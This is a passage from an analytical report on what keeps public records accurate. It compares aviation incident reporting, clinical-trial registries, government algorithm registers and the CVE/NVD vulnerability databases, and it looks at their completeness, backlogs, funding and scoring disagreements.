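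Reporting is voluntary and open to pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. FAA rules prevent the agency from using a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days and meet certain conditions. For example, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found another violation by the same person in the previous five years.

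People who file reports can also learn from other people's. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publish selected accounts in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter. A pilot who files a report may later avoid a mistake that someone else described. This is the kind of direct benefit that Grudin recommended. It gives people a reason to add entries, which the correction loop does not. But the legal protection is an incentive separate from working use, so a pilot can file a report just to protect a licence and never read anyone else's.

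The number of reports does not measure how often something happens, because it also depends on how many people choose to report. If pilots stray from their assigned altitude 1,000 times in one year and report 20% of the cases, they file 200 reports. If they stray only 800 times the next year but report 30% of the cases, they file 240. Reports rise by a fifth even though the number of events has fallen by a fifth. NASA cannot learn the real reporting rate from the reports alone.

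That rate probably also differs between types of event. A pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake has a strong reason to seek protection, while a pilot who notices a confusing chart and breaks no rule has less to gain. Comparing the numbers of altitude and chart reports is therefore a poor way to tell which problem is more common. NASA does not verify most accounts, so some may be mistaken. It warns users that its database can't show how common a problem is, and that a count of reports is at best a minimum.

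Measuring how often something happens requires a sample that does not depend on who decides to report it. NASA tried this in the early 2000s with a telephone survey of randomly chosen pilots, though experts later disputed its methods. Similarly, interviewers for the Dutch address survey visited randomly chosen homes, whether or not anyone had complained about the register.

### Did use cause the accuracy?

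The most direct evidence that using a record improves it comes from Zanzibar, where data quality reportedly rose after the workshops began. This evidence would be more convincing if some districts had received the new software, forms and training without the workshops. A trial could choose those districts at random and compare each district's totals with its clinics' registers before and after. A third group could receive inspections instead of workshops. If the workshop districts improved more than the inspected ones, working with the data probably improved the records in a way that checking alone did not.

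A similar comparison might be possible in the Netherlands with existing data, because government bodies must report errors in the register, while companies that use it can choose whether to. If companies reported almost as many errors per thousand entries they used as government bodies did, that would suggest that people correct a register because they need it. A much lower rate among companies would suggest that government bodies report errors mostly because the law requires it. However, the two groups use the register for different purposes, which could also affect how often they report errors.

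The Business Register provides a little evidence from comparing fields within a record. KVK says the discrepancies it finds usually concern contact details such as email addresses and telephone numbers. These are not authentic data, so officials have no duty to use them, and KVK leaves them out of its score for factual correctness. This fits the idea that use keeps a field accurate, but authentic fields also have stricter quality standards, and a company may change its email address more often than its legal name. A register that officials need less for their daily work, such as the Dutch Algorithm Register, would be a useful comparison, though it also differs in funding and legal force.

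The three cases make it likely that using a record improves its accuracy when someone has arranged for users to act on what they notice. Zanzibar's managers had meetings where colleagues challenged their figures, Dutch officials have a legal duty and a reporting tool, and American pilots have protection from penalties. None of the cases shows that a record stays accurate simply because many people rely on it, and the woman's unexplained fines are evidence against that idea.

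Dutch officials' daily use of the register is also a poor way to find people missing from it. The ministry acknowledges in its letter that many migrant workers from other EU countries are wrongly registered as non-residents with a foreign address. In the 2021 survey, the register listed no one at 50 of the addresses, but interviewers made contact with someone at 23 of them. Statistics Netherlands left all 50 out of its quality figures, partly because anyone living there might already count as an error at the address where they were registered. At the other addresses, interviewers found 48 people who were not registered there.

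## How accurate are records kept because the law requires them?

Clinical-trial registries are the required records whose accuracy has been measured best. A registry is a public list of medical studies. Researchers are supposed to enter each trial before it starts and add a summary of the results after it ends. Otherwise a company could run ten trials of a drug and publish only the two that went well, and doctors would never hear of the other eight. The US government opened the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Medical journals, lawmakers and regulators have since pressed researchers to use it at different times, which helps to separate their effects.

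### Journals, a law and the threat of fines

In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. The rule took effect in July 2005 for new trials, and researchers had until September to register those already under way. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of registered trials rose 73% in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. A 1997 law already required US researchers to register trials of drugs for serious diseases. Many of the new entries may have been for trials outside that law, but how quickly registrations rose suggests that researchers were responding to the risk of losing a publication.

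Journals gave researchers a private benefit for registering trials, but no working use for the entries. Researchers registered in order to publish and never had to look at the entry again. The number of entries also grew more than their quality improved. The share that named a primary outcome, the main thing a trial sets out to measure, rose from 66% to 76%. Without that field, a reader can't check whether researchers later replaced their original outcome with one that gave a better result.

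The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added a legal duty to report results. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. They must report results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The act applies only to certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024 fell outside the act.

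DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and either on time or late for 64%, and the on-time rate had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other sponsors outside the US government. Sponsors with many trials did much better than sponsors with few, perhaps because they can employ people to track deadlines. The same law applied to all of them, so it can't explain these differences.

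At that time the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had not fined anyone for missing results. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* traces the FDA's power to impose such fines to a rule issued in 2016. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. It said then that most sponsors it had previously sent a warning letter went on to comply. This is some evidence that enforcing a legal duty achieves more than the duty alone, but the FDA had sent only a few dozen letters and chose who received them.

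A trial's registration and results belong to the same entry on the same website, so comparing them holds many other factors constant. Researchers had to register a trial to publish it in the leading journals, but they could publish without posting results on the site. The difference between registration and results reporting fits the idea that a private benefit is more effective than an unenforced law. However, registering a trial also takes much less work than summarising its results, which may explain some of the difference.

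An older study, *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*, compared three groups of trials to try to isolate the law's effect. One group ended before the law, one ended afterwards but was exempt, and one ended afterwards and had to report results. The exempt group matters because ClinicalTrials.gov only began accepting results in 2008, so reporting could have increased even without a legal duty. The study concluded that the law was working, although sponsors had posted results for only 73 of the 243 trials across all three groups.

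Some sponsors post results without having to. Nearly half of the studies with results in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* did not seem to fall under the act. The same study found that only half of the completed trials with results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a test of significance for the first primary outcome. So sponsors can meet a deadline and still leave out the number a doctor most wants. The results they post may be largely correct. The study cites a comparison which found that posted results mostly agreed with the FDA's own reports on newly approved drugs. Those trials are a favourable sample, though, because FDA reviewers had already examined them closely.

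### The Dutch Algorithm Register

The Dutch Algorithm Register is a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use. The government launched it in 2022, after a scandal in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. No Dutch law requires government bodies to use the register, but it is a compliance record because national policy asked them to publish all "impactful" algorithms, broadly those behind decisions that affect people or organisations, by the end of 2025. The register held 675 descriptions at the start of 2025, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (BZK), and 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

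For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433, of which only 22, or 5%, were in the register. That percentage is a harsh measure of the register's completeness, because 167 of the systems were experiments, 141 had ended, and policy did not require organisations to publish everything. Only 120 were in use. But even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered just 18% of the AI systems in use.

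Open State, a group that campaigns for open government, calculated an even lower figure of 2% in *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024). This was the share of impactful algorithms that officials had published after two years, but Open State had to estimate how many existed.

The Court of Audit did not check the organisations' lists, which may also have had gaps. One organisation told the auditors that software increasingly comes with AI built in, so a government body can acquire AI without knowing it. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter about software that picks out cases for closer inspection, BZK wrote that public bodies may not recognise all of these tools, partly because it is unclear what counts as one. A stricter duty to register would not help much here, because officials can't register a system they don't know they have.

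Deadlines did prompt organisations to add entries. The register gained 251 descriptions from September to December 2025, as the deadline approached, and 135 in the next five months, a drop from about 63 a month to 27. By the later period, some ministries had relaxed the target. The health ministry (VWS) told each of its organisations to publish at least one impactful algorithm by the end of 2025, however many it had, and the rest in 2026.

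The number of entries also depends on how much effort each body makes. The small municipality of Asten had published 13 descriptions by June 2026, while the nearby city of Eindhoven had published six. Asten probably does not use twice as many algorithms as Eindhoven. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined the register but published nothing. More than half of all the descriptions, 757, were of "other algorithms", the category for those that are neither high-risk nor impactful. Officials have therefore described many algorithms that were not a policy priority, and some that were may still be missing.

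The earliest check of the register's entries is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* (Janssen, 2023). It found that 54.86% of fields were empty when the register had about 160 algorithms. A field for describing the human-rights impact assessment was blank in 98% of entries. In one entry, officials answered that an algorithm did not use the national register of residents, then explained in the next field that it did.

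Janssen also reported that only 9% of web addresses were correct, but this test checked their format and seems to have counted blanks as errors. The main problem was that officials left the web address field blank in 89% of entries. If both figures refer to the same field, about three-quarters of the addresses they did enter had a valid format.

Later figures for completeness are better. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) examined 8,368 records from around the world. In the Dutch register, which had grown to 1,507 entries, officials had filled in about 84% of the fields. The comparison with 2023 is only approximate, because Das and Guha grouped each register's fields into 23 common topics and ignored the rest. They did not check whether the answers were true. In 2025 BZK asked the government's audit service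 to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

It is harder to know how current the entries are. Each has a date of last change, such as 16 April 2026 for an algorithm that helps health inspectors decide which new care providers to look at first. But a recent date does not prove the contents are up to date, as the Ray vulnerability showed. Das and Guha found that 91% of Dutch entries describe a system as in use. That could be accurate, or officials could be forgetting to change the status when they retire a system. To find out, someone would have to ask the organisations.

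### British and American inventories

British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, also under a policy rather than a law. In March 2025 parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress, noting that departments had published only 33 records by that January. Das and Guha counted 133 by the summer of 2026, with nearly every field filled in.

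They also compared several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European list of government AI projects, and confirmed by hand which systems were on both.

| Country | Entries in national register | Fields filled in | Systems on the European list that are also in the national register |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 133 | almost 100% | 6 of 135 (4%) |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | about 84% | 9 of 168 (5%) |
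| France | 120 | about 83% | 17 of 80 (21%) |
| Norway | 179 | about 65% | 48 of 65 (74%) |

The UK has the most complete entries and the smallest overlap, while Norway has the least complete entries and the largest overlap. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Das and Guha warn that a low overlap may only mean that two lists define AI differently or cover different bodies. They may also have missed some matches. Still, an auditor would find few blanks in the 133 British entries but learn nothing from them about the 129 systems that are only on the European list.

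US federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses each year, as a 2020 presidential order and a 2022 law require. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information for every use they listed. The inventories have since grown to 3,611 entries, but Das and Guha found that agencies had filled in only 54.9% of the fields on average, the lowest of any register they examined.

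That comparison is unfair to the American inventory, which covers the most topics (21 of 23) and is the only one to include how people can appeal. Argentina's register is 100% complete but covers five topics, while an American entry that is 54.9% complete would still contain answers on about 11. Some of the blanks may also be reasonable, because nearly 45% of the American entries describe systems still in development, and agencies may not yet have decided how people could appeal.

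An annual inventory can also go out of date between editions. If an agency retires a system a month after publishing one, the system may stay listed as active for most of a year.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will create a register with a stronger legal basis. Companies that provide AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking, will have to enter each system in a public EU database before they sell it. Public authorities will have to register their use of such systems. Each entry will name the provider, state the system's purpose, briefly describe its data and logic, and show whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. Providers must keep their entries up to date, and they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if they don't register. Entries about policing, migration and border control will go into a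 non-public section.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that providers must register and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Registration depends on a system counting as high-risk, so in practice it is postponed too, and there will be little evidence about the accuracy of the database before 2028.

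The database resembles the journals' rule in that a company must register a high-risk system before selling it. But providers decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and the Court of Audit pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category, which brings fewer duties. Three Dutch organisations had classified their systems for comparing fingerprints as minimal, limited and high risk. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which would justify the different classifications. As adopted in 2024, the act also required providers to register a system when they claimed an exemption from the high-risk category, so outsiders could at least see such claims and challenge them.

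### When an obligation works

The best argument for requiring records by law is that the requirement covers people who would never volunteer them. A company whose drug trial failed has a reason not to report it, as does a public body with an embarrassing algorithm. If registration is optional, those with the least to hide are likely to register first. Using the records for more than compliance can't correct this bias, because readers seldom notice that an entry is missing.

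Most governments have not made AI registers mandatory. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government, but only three had a mandatory register of those uses and ten had an optional one. Germany has no federal register. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, found at least five German initiatives with different scopes and aims, and judged that these initiatives would probably need several changes to be useful.

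The Dutch government considered making registration a legal duty in 2025 but decided against it for the time being. Its officials advised in a briefing note (BZK, 2025) that a law would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. The note gives no figures. The American trials suggest that a duty with little supervision leaves a large share of the record missing, so a cheaper law without that system might not have achieved much. Whether an enforced duty is worth the time and money depends on how much harm the missing entries conceal, which nobody can judge without knowing what they are.

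Money and staff also matter, as they do for the Dutch registers of residents and businesses. ClinicalTrials.gov has a further advantage over every register of government AI. Each registered trial has a completion date, so anyone can calculate when its results are due and name the sponsors who are late. This is how DeVito and colleagues could count missing results. The eight-hour periods on Mr Wood's temperature chart likewise show when an entry is due. Nobody has a comparable list of the algorithms a Dutch municipality should have published, so Zwolle's lack of entries could mean it is late or has nothing to report.

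A requirement to file a record is easier to enforce than a requirement that the record be accurate. The FDA can tell from the registry alone that a sponsor has missed a deadline, but someone has to compare the posted results with the trial's own data to find out whether they are correct.

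## What keeps CVE records complete and current, and what does not?

Unlike officials, who can usually do their jobs without opening an algorithm register, security staff need CVE records to decide what to patch. Software vendors also use the records to tell customers about flaws. But this heavy use does not guarantee that the records are complete. In April 2026, NIST, which adds much of the detail that users rely on, stopped trying to complete every record.

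### From a discovery to an alert

Matt Gilman found the flaw identified as CVE-2024-56512. Apache, an open-source software foundation, is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could assign the identifier and write the record itself. NIST then copied the record into its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and analysed it. *Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) traced this record and 42 others from one database to the next and found that none of the finders' names survived.

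According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), the finder of a flaw normally reports it to the vendor and often allows 90 days for a fix. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) usually reserves an identifier when it accepts the report or confirms the flaw, and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public. If the vendor doesn't respond, the finder can get an identifier from an independent CNA such as VulDB.

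NIST's analysts then enrich the record, partly by adding standard names for the affected products. A company's scanner compares those names with a list of the software the company runs and raises an alert if it finds a match. An engineer follows the record's links to the vendor's advisory and installs the fix.

| Field | Who needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Everyone who discusses the flaw | People can't tell whether two reports describe the same flaw |
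| Affected products and versions | Scanners and the engineers who run them | The scanner may raise no alert |
| Severity score | Managers who decide what to fix first | Staff may fix a minor flaw before a serious one |
| Weakness type | Developers and researchers | Similar flaws are harder to find |
| Links to advisories | Engineers who install fixes | Someone has to search for the fix |
| Credits | The finder | The finder gets no lasting public recognition |

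An empty product field is especially dangerous because a scanner that depends on it has nothing to compare, so a company affected by the flaw gets the same clean report as one that isn't. An engineer who read the description might recognise the product, but few companies could have someone read every description. The total number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

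The CVE format requires CNAs to include the product field, and Syed found it in all 238 GitHub-assigned records in one sample. But the field can be present and contain no information, as in MITRE's entry for Ray.

### How the NVD fell behind

NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but a backlog built up from early 2024, and NIST (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to clear it. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but that was still too few. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

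On 15 April 2026, NIST changed its policy to enrich records that meet its priority criteria and label the rest "lowest priority". It also moved every backlogged record published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and may return to these records if resources allow. NIST admits that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws and invites users to request enrichment by email.

The new policy also affects how current records stay. NIST used to re-analyse every enriched record that someone later modified, but it now does so only if it knows that the change materially affects its own data. If a vendor adds an affected version and nobody alerts NIST, the NVD's product list could still omit that version.

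The number of new records has since grown faster than expected. In September, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and the actual total passed that figure six weeks before the year ended. The average rose from about 260 new records a day before 18 September to about 540 a day over the next two months. If NIST enriched 42,000 records again in 2026, it would cover less than half of the year's total.

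AI is one cause of the increase. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Mosk found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which could not use the model. Microsoft disclosed an average of about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September.

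Mosk's data also show that product information can arrive late. On 10 September, 71% of the Glasswing firms' records published since early June had standard product data in the NVD. By 28 October, 93% did. These firms make some of the world's most widely used software, so records for less prominent products may well get this data later. Delays of weeks matter because, before the launch, attackers exploited 1.8% of these firms' flaws within two months of publication.

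The timing helps separate the effect of use from that of labour. There is no sign that people lost interest in the NVD in 2024, and Syed cites a survey in which users named missing and incomplete entries among their main complaints. They still needed the data and had noticed the gaps, but NIST lacked the capacity to fill them. In the correction-loop model, the chance of repair had fallen, and having more readers could not make up for that.

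Users' needs did influence which records NIST completed. NIST has always given priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are the ones security teams most urgently need to fix, and none of those were in the backlog. So users' needs can help direct limited work to the right records, even if they don't increase the amount of work done. But this depends on someone noticing an attack and recording it, which CISA failed to do in its note on Ray.

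### Why so many users did not fix it

Suppose an analyst needs one hour to work out which versions of a program a flaw affects, and 5,000 companies run that program. If each company does this for itself, together they spend 5,000 hours on a job that one analyst could do once and publish for everyone. But a company gains little from publishing an answer it has already found, and others can avoid the work by waiting for someone else to publish.

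Economists call this free-riding. It usually affects public goods, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. Mascellino reports that CISA describes the CVE Program as an "essential public good". Free-riding is a larger version of the problem Grudin described with meeting schedulers. Although a small office can make everyone keep a calendar, nobody can make every company that uses the NVD contribute an analyst.

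*VDB Woes*, a December 2026 post (Jericho, 2026), lists what users ask of vulnerability databases: more information, more ways to connect to the data, faster updates and fewer mistakes. Jericho considered the time needed for analysis, and therefore the size of the team, one of the two biggest hurdles. The other was that the job never ends and keeps taking longer. Maintainers can learn what is wrong from users' requests, but the requests also add to their work.

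NIST's new email address, where users can ask for a record to be enriched, has the same weakness, because NIST promises only to schedule the work "as resources allow". Requests for more records would lengthen the queue without giving NIST more analysts, but they could still help it choose which records to do first.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that NIST had also invited the public to comment on how to modernise the database and adapt it to AI-powered vulnerability research. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026) gave the deadline as 13 October. Automated enrichment could reduce the work each record needs, which might help more than recruiting users to do that work. But someone would still have to check the results, because a wrong version entered by an AI system could do as much harm as a blank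 field.

### Who fills the gaps

CNAs now do more of the work on CVE records. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang counted 458 of them in mid-2025 (*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and Syed counted 543 in August 2026, so the work can be shared among hundreds of organisations. Many CNAs are vendors that write records for their own products, so they know which versions a flaw affects. These vendors need an identifier to announce a flaw, but they have less to gain from filling in details that mainly help other companies' scanners.

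CISA adds severity scores, product details and notes on exploitation to CVE records through a project called Vulnrichment. Zhang and colleagues describe CISA as the only organisation authorised to add such data to other CNAs' records, but CISA plans to authorise others. More contributors would increase capacity, but they could make mistakes like CISA's incomplete version list for Ray.

Developers of open-source software can also use the GitHub Advisory Database and OSV. Of the 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, Mosk found 67% in GitHub's database and 42% in OSV. An entry in either may be little more than a copy, as GitHub's entry for Ray once was. Both databases are meant mainly for open-source software, so a company that runs commercial network equipment still needs another source.

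The databases do not always list the same flaws. Syed looked up the CVE identifiers for 309 reviewed GitHub advisories and found that six had no record on the CVE Program's own service. Another advisory appeared on GitHub's website but was missing from the files that other databases copy. These gaps are few, but a user who checks only one source would not know about them.

Commercial firms fill some of the remaining gaps. The security firm VulnCheck, which is also a CNA, keeps a larger catalogue of exploited flaws than CISA does. Mosk relied on its data, as did Zhang and colleagues. A firm like this can pay its analysts by charging customers for better records. But if it sells its corrections without sending them to NIST or the issuing CNA, the public record stays wrong for everyone else.

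With so many sources, users have to combine them. Mosk matched each flaw to a firm using NVD product data, the CNA's own list of vendors, the CNA's identity and links to vendors' advisories. The NVD also lists the operating system an application runs on, so Mosk had to remove 3,036 flaws that would otherwise have counted as Microsoft's. Listing the operating system was probably correct for a scanner that needs data on the whole setup, but it would have misled a researcher counting each company's flaws.

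### When two sources disagree about severity

When both a CNA and NIST score a flaw, users can compare their answers. Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), scorers answer eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a victim has to click on something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues collected scores from 1999 to January 2025 and found 44,180 flaws that both NIST and a CNA had scored. For each flaw, they counted how many of the eight answers differed.

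They then took the median count for each CNA. For 194 of 266 CNAs (73%), the median was at least one, meaning that the CNA and the NVD disagreed on one or more answers for at least half of the flaws they both scored. This figure is not the share of records with conflicting scores, because a CNA with a handful of records counts as much as one with thousands. In the slightly smaller set of 43,997 records that Zhang and colleagues used for their regressions, scores conflicted in 26,931 (61%).

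Some CNAs also score similar flaws inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's records that had identical descriptions, weakness types and products. Of the 159 groups, 75 contained records that were scored differently. Microsoft may have known about differences that the descriptions left out, but a reader of the public record could not tell why one flaw scored higher than another.

To find the causes, the researchers asked the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts. They identified eight causes, including human error and ambiguous scoring rules. The two most common, which each applied to five of 12 examples, were descriptions with too little detail and CNAs having information that NIST's analysts lacked. NIST's analysts said that when key details are missing, they may have to score a flaw by its worst plausible case.

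Two different scores for the same flaw can both be right if they describe different systems. One CNA pointed out that a version of Linux may switch on a protective feature by default, which makes a flaw harder to exploit there than in the original software. A company would need to know which score applies to its own machines, and it cannot learn that from a single number in a database.

Agreement among databases does not prove that a score is right. Zhang and colleagues examined a flaw in runC, a tool that keeps programs in separate compartments called containers. The NVD, Red Hat and Canonical all recorded that an attacker would need no special privileges, while SUSE recorded that an attacker would need low privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack disagreed with all four, because in their experience the attacker needed full administrator rights inside the container.

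Zhang and colleagues' regression suggests that vendors tend to give higher scores than other kinds of CNA, but it doesn't support their conclusion that vendors also tend to score higher than the NVD when the two disagree. That conclusion would be reassuring, since a vendor might be expected to play down flaws in its own products. However, the regression's baseline is almost 1.5 points below the NVD, and adding the estimated effect for vendors, about 1.2 points, brings them close to the NVD's scores but not above them.

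The disagreement appears to have shrunk since 2025. From February 2025 to March 2026, only 27 of 174 CNAs (16%) had a median of at least one difference, compared with 48% earlier by the same method. But this method treats a flaw that only the CNA scored as if the NVD had given it the same score, because many users would read it that way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from NIST scoring fewer flaws during its backlog.

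There are also signs of real improvement. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%, and one CNA told the researchers it had started publishing more detail. In April 2026, however, NIST stopped routinely scoring flaws that a CNA has already scored. Visible disagreement over scores will probably keep falling, but users will lose an independent check that could have revealed a CNA's mistakes.

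Software trained on these scores, even on thousands of records, can inherit differences in how organisations score flaws. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an AI model that predicts CVSS answers from a flaw's description, then tested it on records from different CNAs. For Wordfence, which covers flaws in WordPress websites, the model's accuracy in predicting whether an attack requires the victim to do anything was about 40% lower than the published result.

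### Fields that no scanner reads

A CVE record can include both a severity score and a credit for whoever found the flaw, but no scanner needs the credit to raise an alert. Syed examined 238 CVE records written by GitHub for flaws whose finders GitHub had already named on its own website. None of the records contained a credit, but all of them had a severity score and a weakness type, which the CVE format also leaves optional. Those two fields help people prioritise and fix flaws, while a credit mainly benefits the finder.

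This pattern fits the idea that a field stays complete when people use it in their work, but GitHub's software could explain it by itself. GitHub's instructions describe credits as optional, and the program that creates CVE records may never have included them. Syed warns against treating the omission as a deliberate choice to withhold credit.

Results for other CNAs also suggest that fixed procedures matter more than individual decisions. In a census of 4,889 records from summer 2026, 46.9% had credits. Among the 37 CNAs with at least 20 records, 16 never included credits and 13 included them at least 95% of the time. Syed gives the census period as two weeks in one place and ten weeks in another. Two weeks is more plausible, because ten weeks would have produced many more records at that year's rate.

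CNAs that depend on outside researchers seem to take more care over credits. VulDB and Patchstack, which issue identifiers for flaws that researchers report to them, credited someone in almost every record. Microsoft, GitHub and the Linux CNA credited nobody in 1,424 records between them. Recognition is one of the main rewards for finding a flaw, so a CNA that wants more reports has a reason to credit researchers.

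The missing credits also show that an error can remain uncorrected after someone reports it. In January 2023 a user told GitHub that its advisory files left out credited names that appeared on its website. GitHub replied two months later that including them would have made the project two to three times as much work, and that it hoped to return to the problem. GitHub had not fixed the problem by August 2026. In the user's example, GitHub's website named the person credited, but neither the advisory file nor the CVE record did.

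The NVD has no field for credits, so adding the names to CVE records would not get them into the NVD. This is why Gilman's name disappeared even though Apache had recorded it. The NVD is incomplete here in Wand and Wang's narrow sense, and only changing its design can fix that.

Mosk needed finder credits to study whether companies or outside researchers were finding the new flaws, but the CVE List named a finder for only 43.4% of records. Mosk raised the share to 73.0% by searching vendors' advisories, bug-bounty programmes and code changes. The added names went into a separate research database, so this work did not in itself fill the blanks in the CVE List.

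Errors can also persist in basic fields such as publication time, which is wrong in most of MITRE's own recent CVE records. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027. A scanner can match a product without the exact publication time, but anyone measuring how long attackers or vendors take to respond needs it.

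### Who pays for the list

MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program was due to expire on 16 April 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025), MITRE said the website would stay online but would gain no new CVEs after that date. MITRE warned that national databases, security tools and the response to attacks would suffer. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) valued the contract at $57.8 million. CISA extended it for 11 months, hours before it was due to expire.

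Accounts of what went wrong differ. At the time, a MITRE vice-president said that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the service running. CISA later said that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with administering the contract. Either way, a service that companies around the world depended on came within hours of stopping because a single customer had not yet renewed its contract.

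The threat of losing the whole list got a quick response. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that some members of the CVE Board, which advises the programme, announced a new foundation to take it over. They said there had long been concerns that relying on a single government sponsor made the list less sustainable and neutral. MITRE described overwhelming support from industry and the security community within 24 hours. This showed how much people valued the list, but CISA still paid for the extension.

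By March 2026, CISA and MITRE had negotiated the new contract that Brumfield described. It reduces the risk that CVE identifiers will stop being issued, but it does not pay for NIST to enrich the records. About five weeks after Brumfield's report, NIST announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record. Secure funding for one part of the process therefore does not keep the whole record complete.

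It is hard to say how much more money the programme needs because its annual operating budget is not public, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* criticises. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reported in 2025 that CISA was considering other sources of funding. Large users could pay a share, as the government bodies that use the Dutch residents' register do, but companies would have little reason to pay voluntarily if the data stayed free. CISA opposes handing the programme to private owners because they could put shareholders ahead of national security.

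A planned amendment to the annual defence bill would write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials later warned Congress against rigid rules that could prevent the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could make it harder to abandon the list, but, as with the clinical-trial registry, it would probably not fill the gaps by itself.

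CISA's plan for better records has no deadlines yet. Its September 2026 framework suggests measuring the share of records that meet set quality criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. The experts Starks interviewed were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released baseline figures or addressed how to identify software consistently. The number of corrections would also be hard to interpret, because it could rise if CNAs made more mistakes or if users reported more of the old ones.

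### Working use mixed with compliance

Many companies consult CVE records partly because they have to. Zhang and colleagues list US executive orders and the payment-card industry's security rules among the requirements that rely on NVD data. They also cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and general security standards, under which organisations are expected to assess flaws and fix the serious ones promptly.

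An engineer wants the score that best matches the company's own systems, but a manager with a compliance deadline for fixing serious flaws could be tempted to pick the lower of two published scores to reduce urgent work. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which source to follow and how to settle conflicts. An auditor could then check that the company had followed its own rule, but this would not show whether the score was correct.

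It is unclear how much of CVE's success comes from compliance and how much from engineering use, because auditors and engineers both benefit from its common identifiers and from NIST's decision to prioritize exploited flaws. The reason for the backlog is clearer. Both groups wanted enriched records, but tens of thousands of new records arrived each year, faster than paid staff could complete them.

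## Who uses AI incident trackers, and what do the trackers miss?

A developer can launch an AI product without ever checking an incident tracker, whereas a security team that ignores CVE records will eventually leave a known flaw unpatched. It is therefore harder to tell who depends on AI incident trackers, and who would notice a wrong or missing entry.

### How five trackers collect their cases

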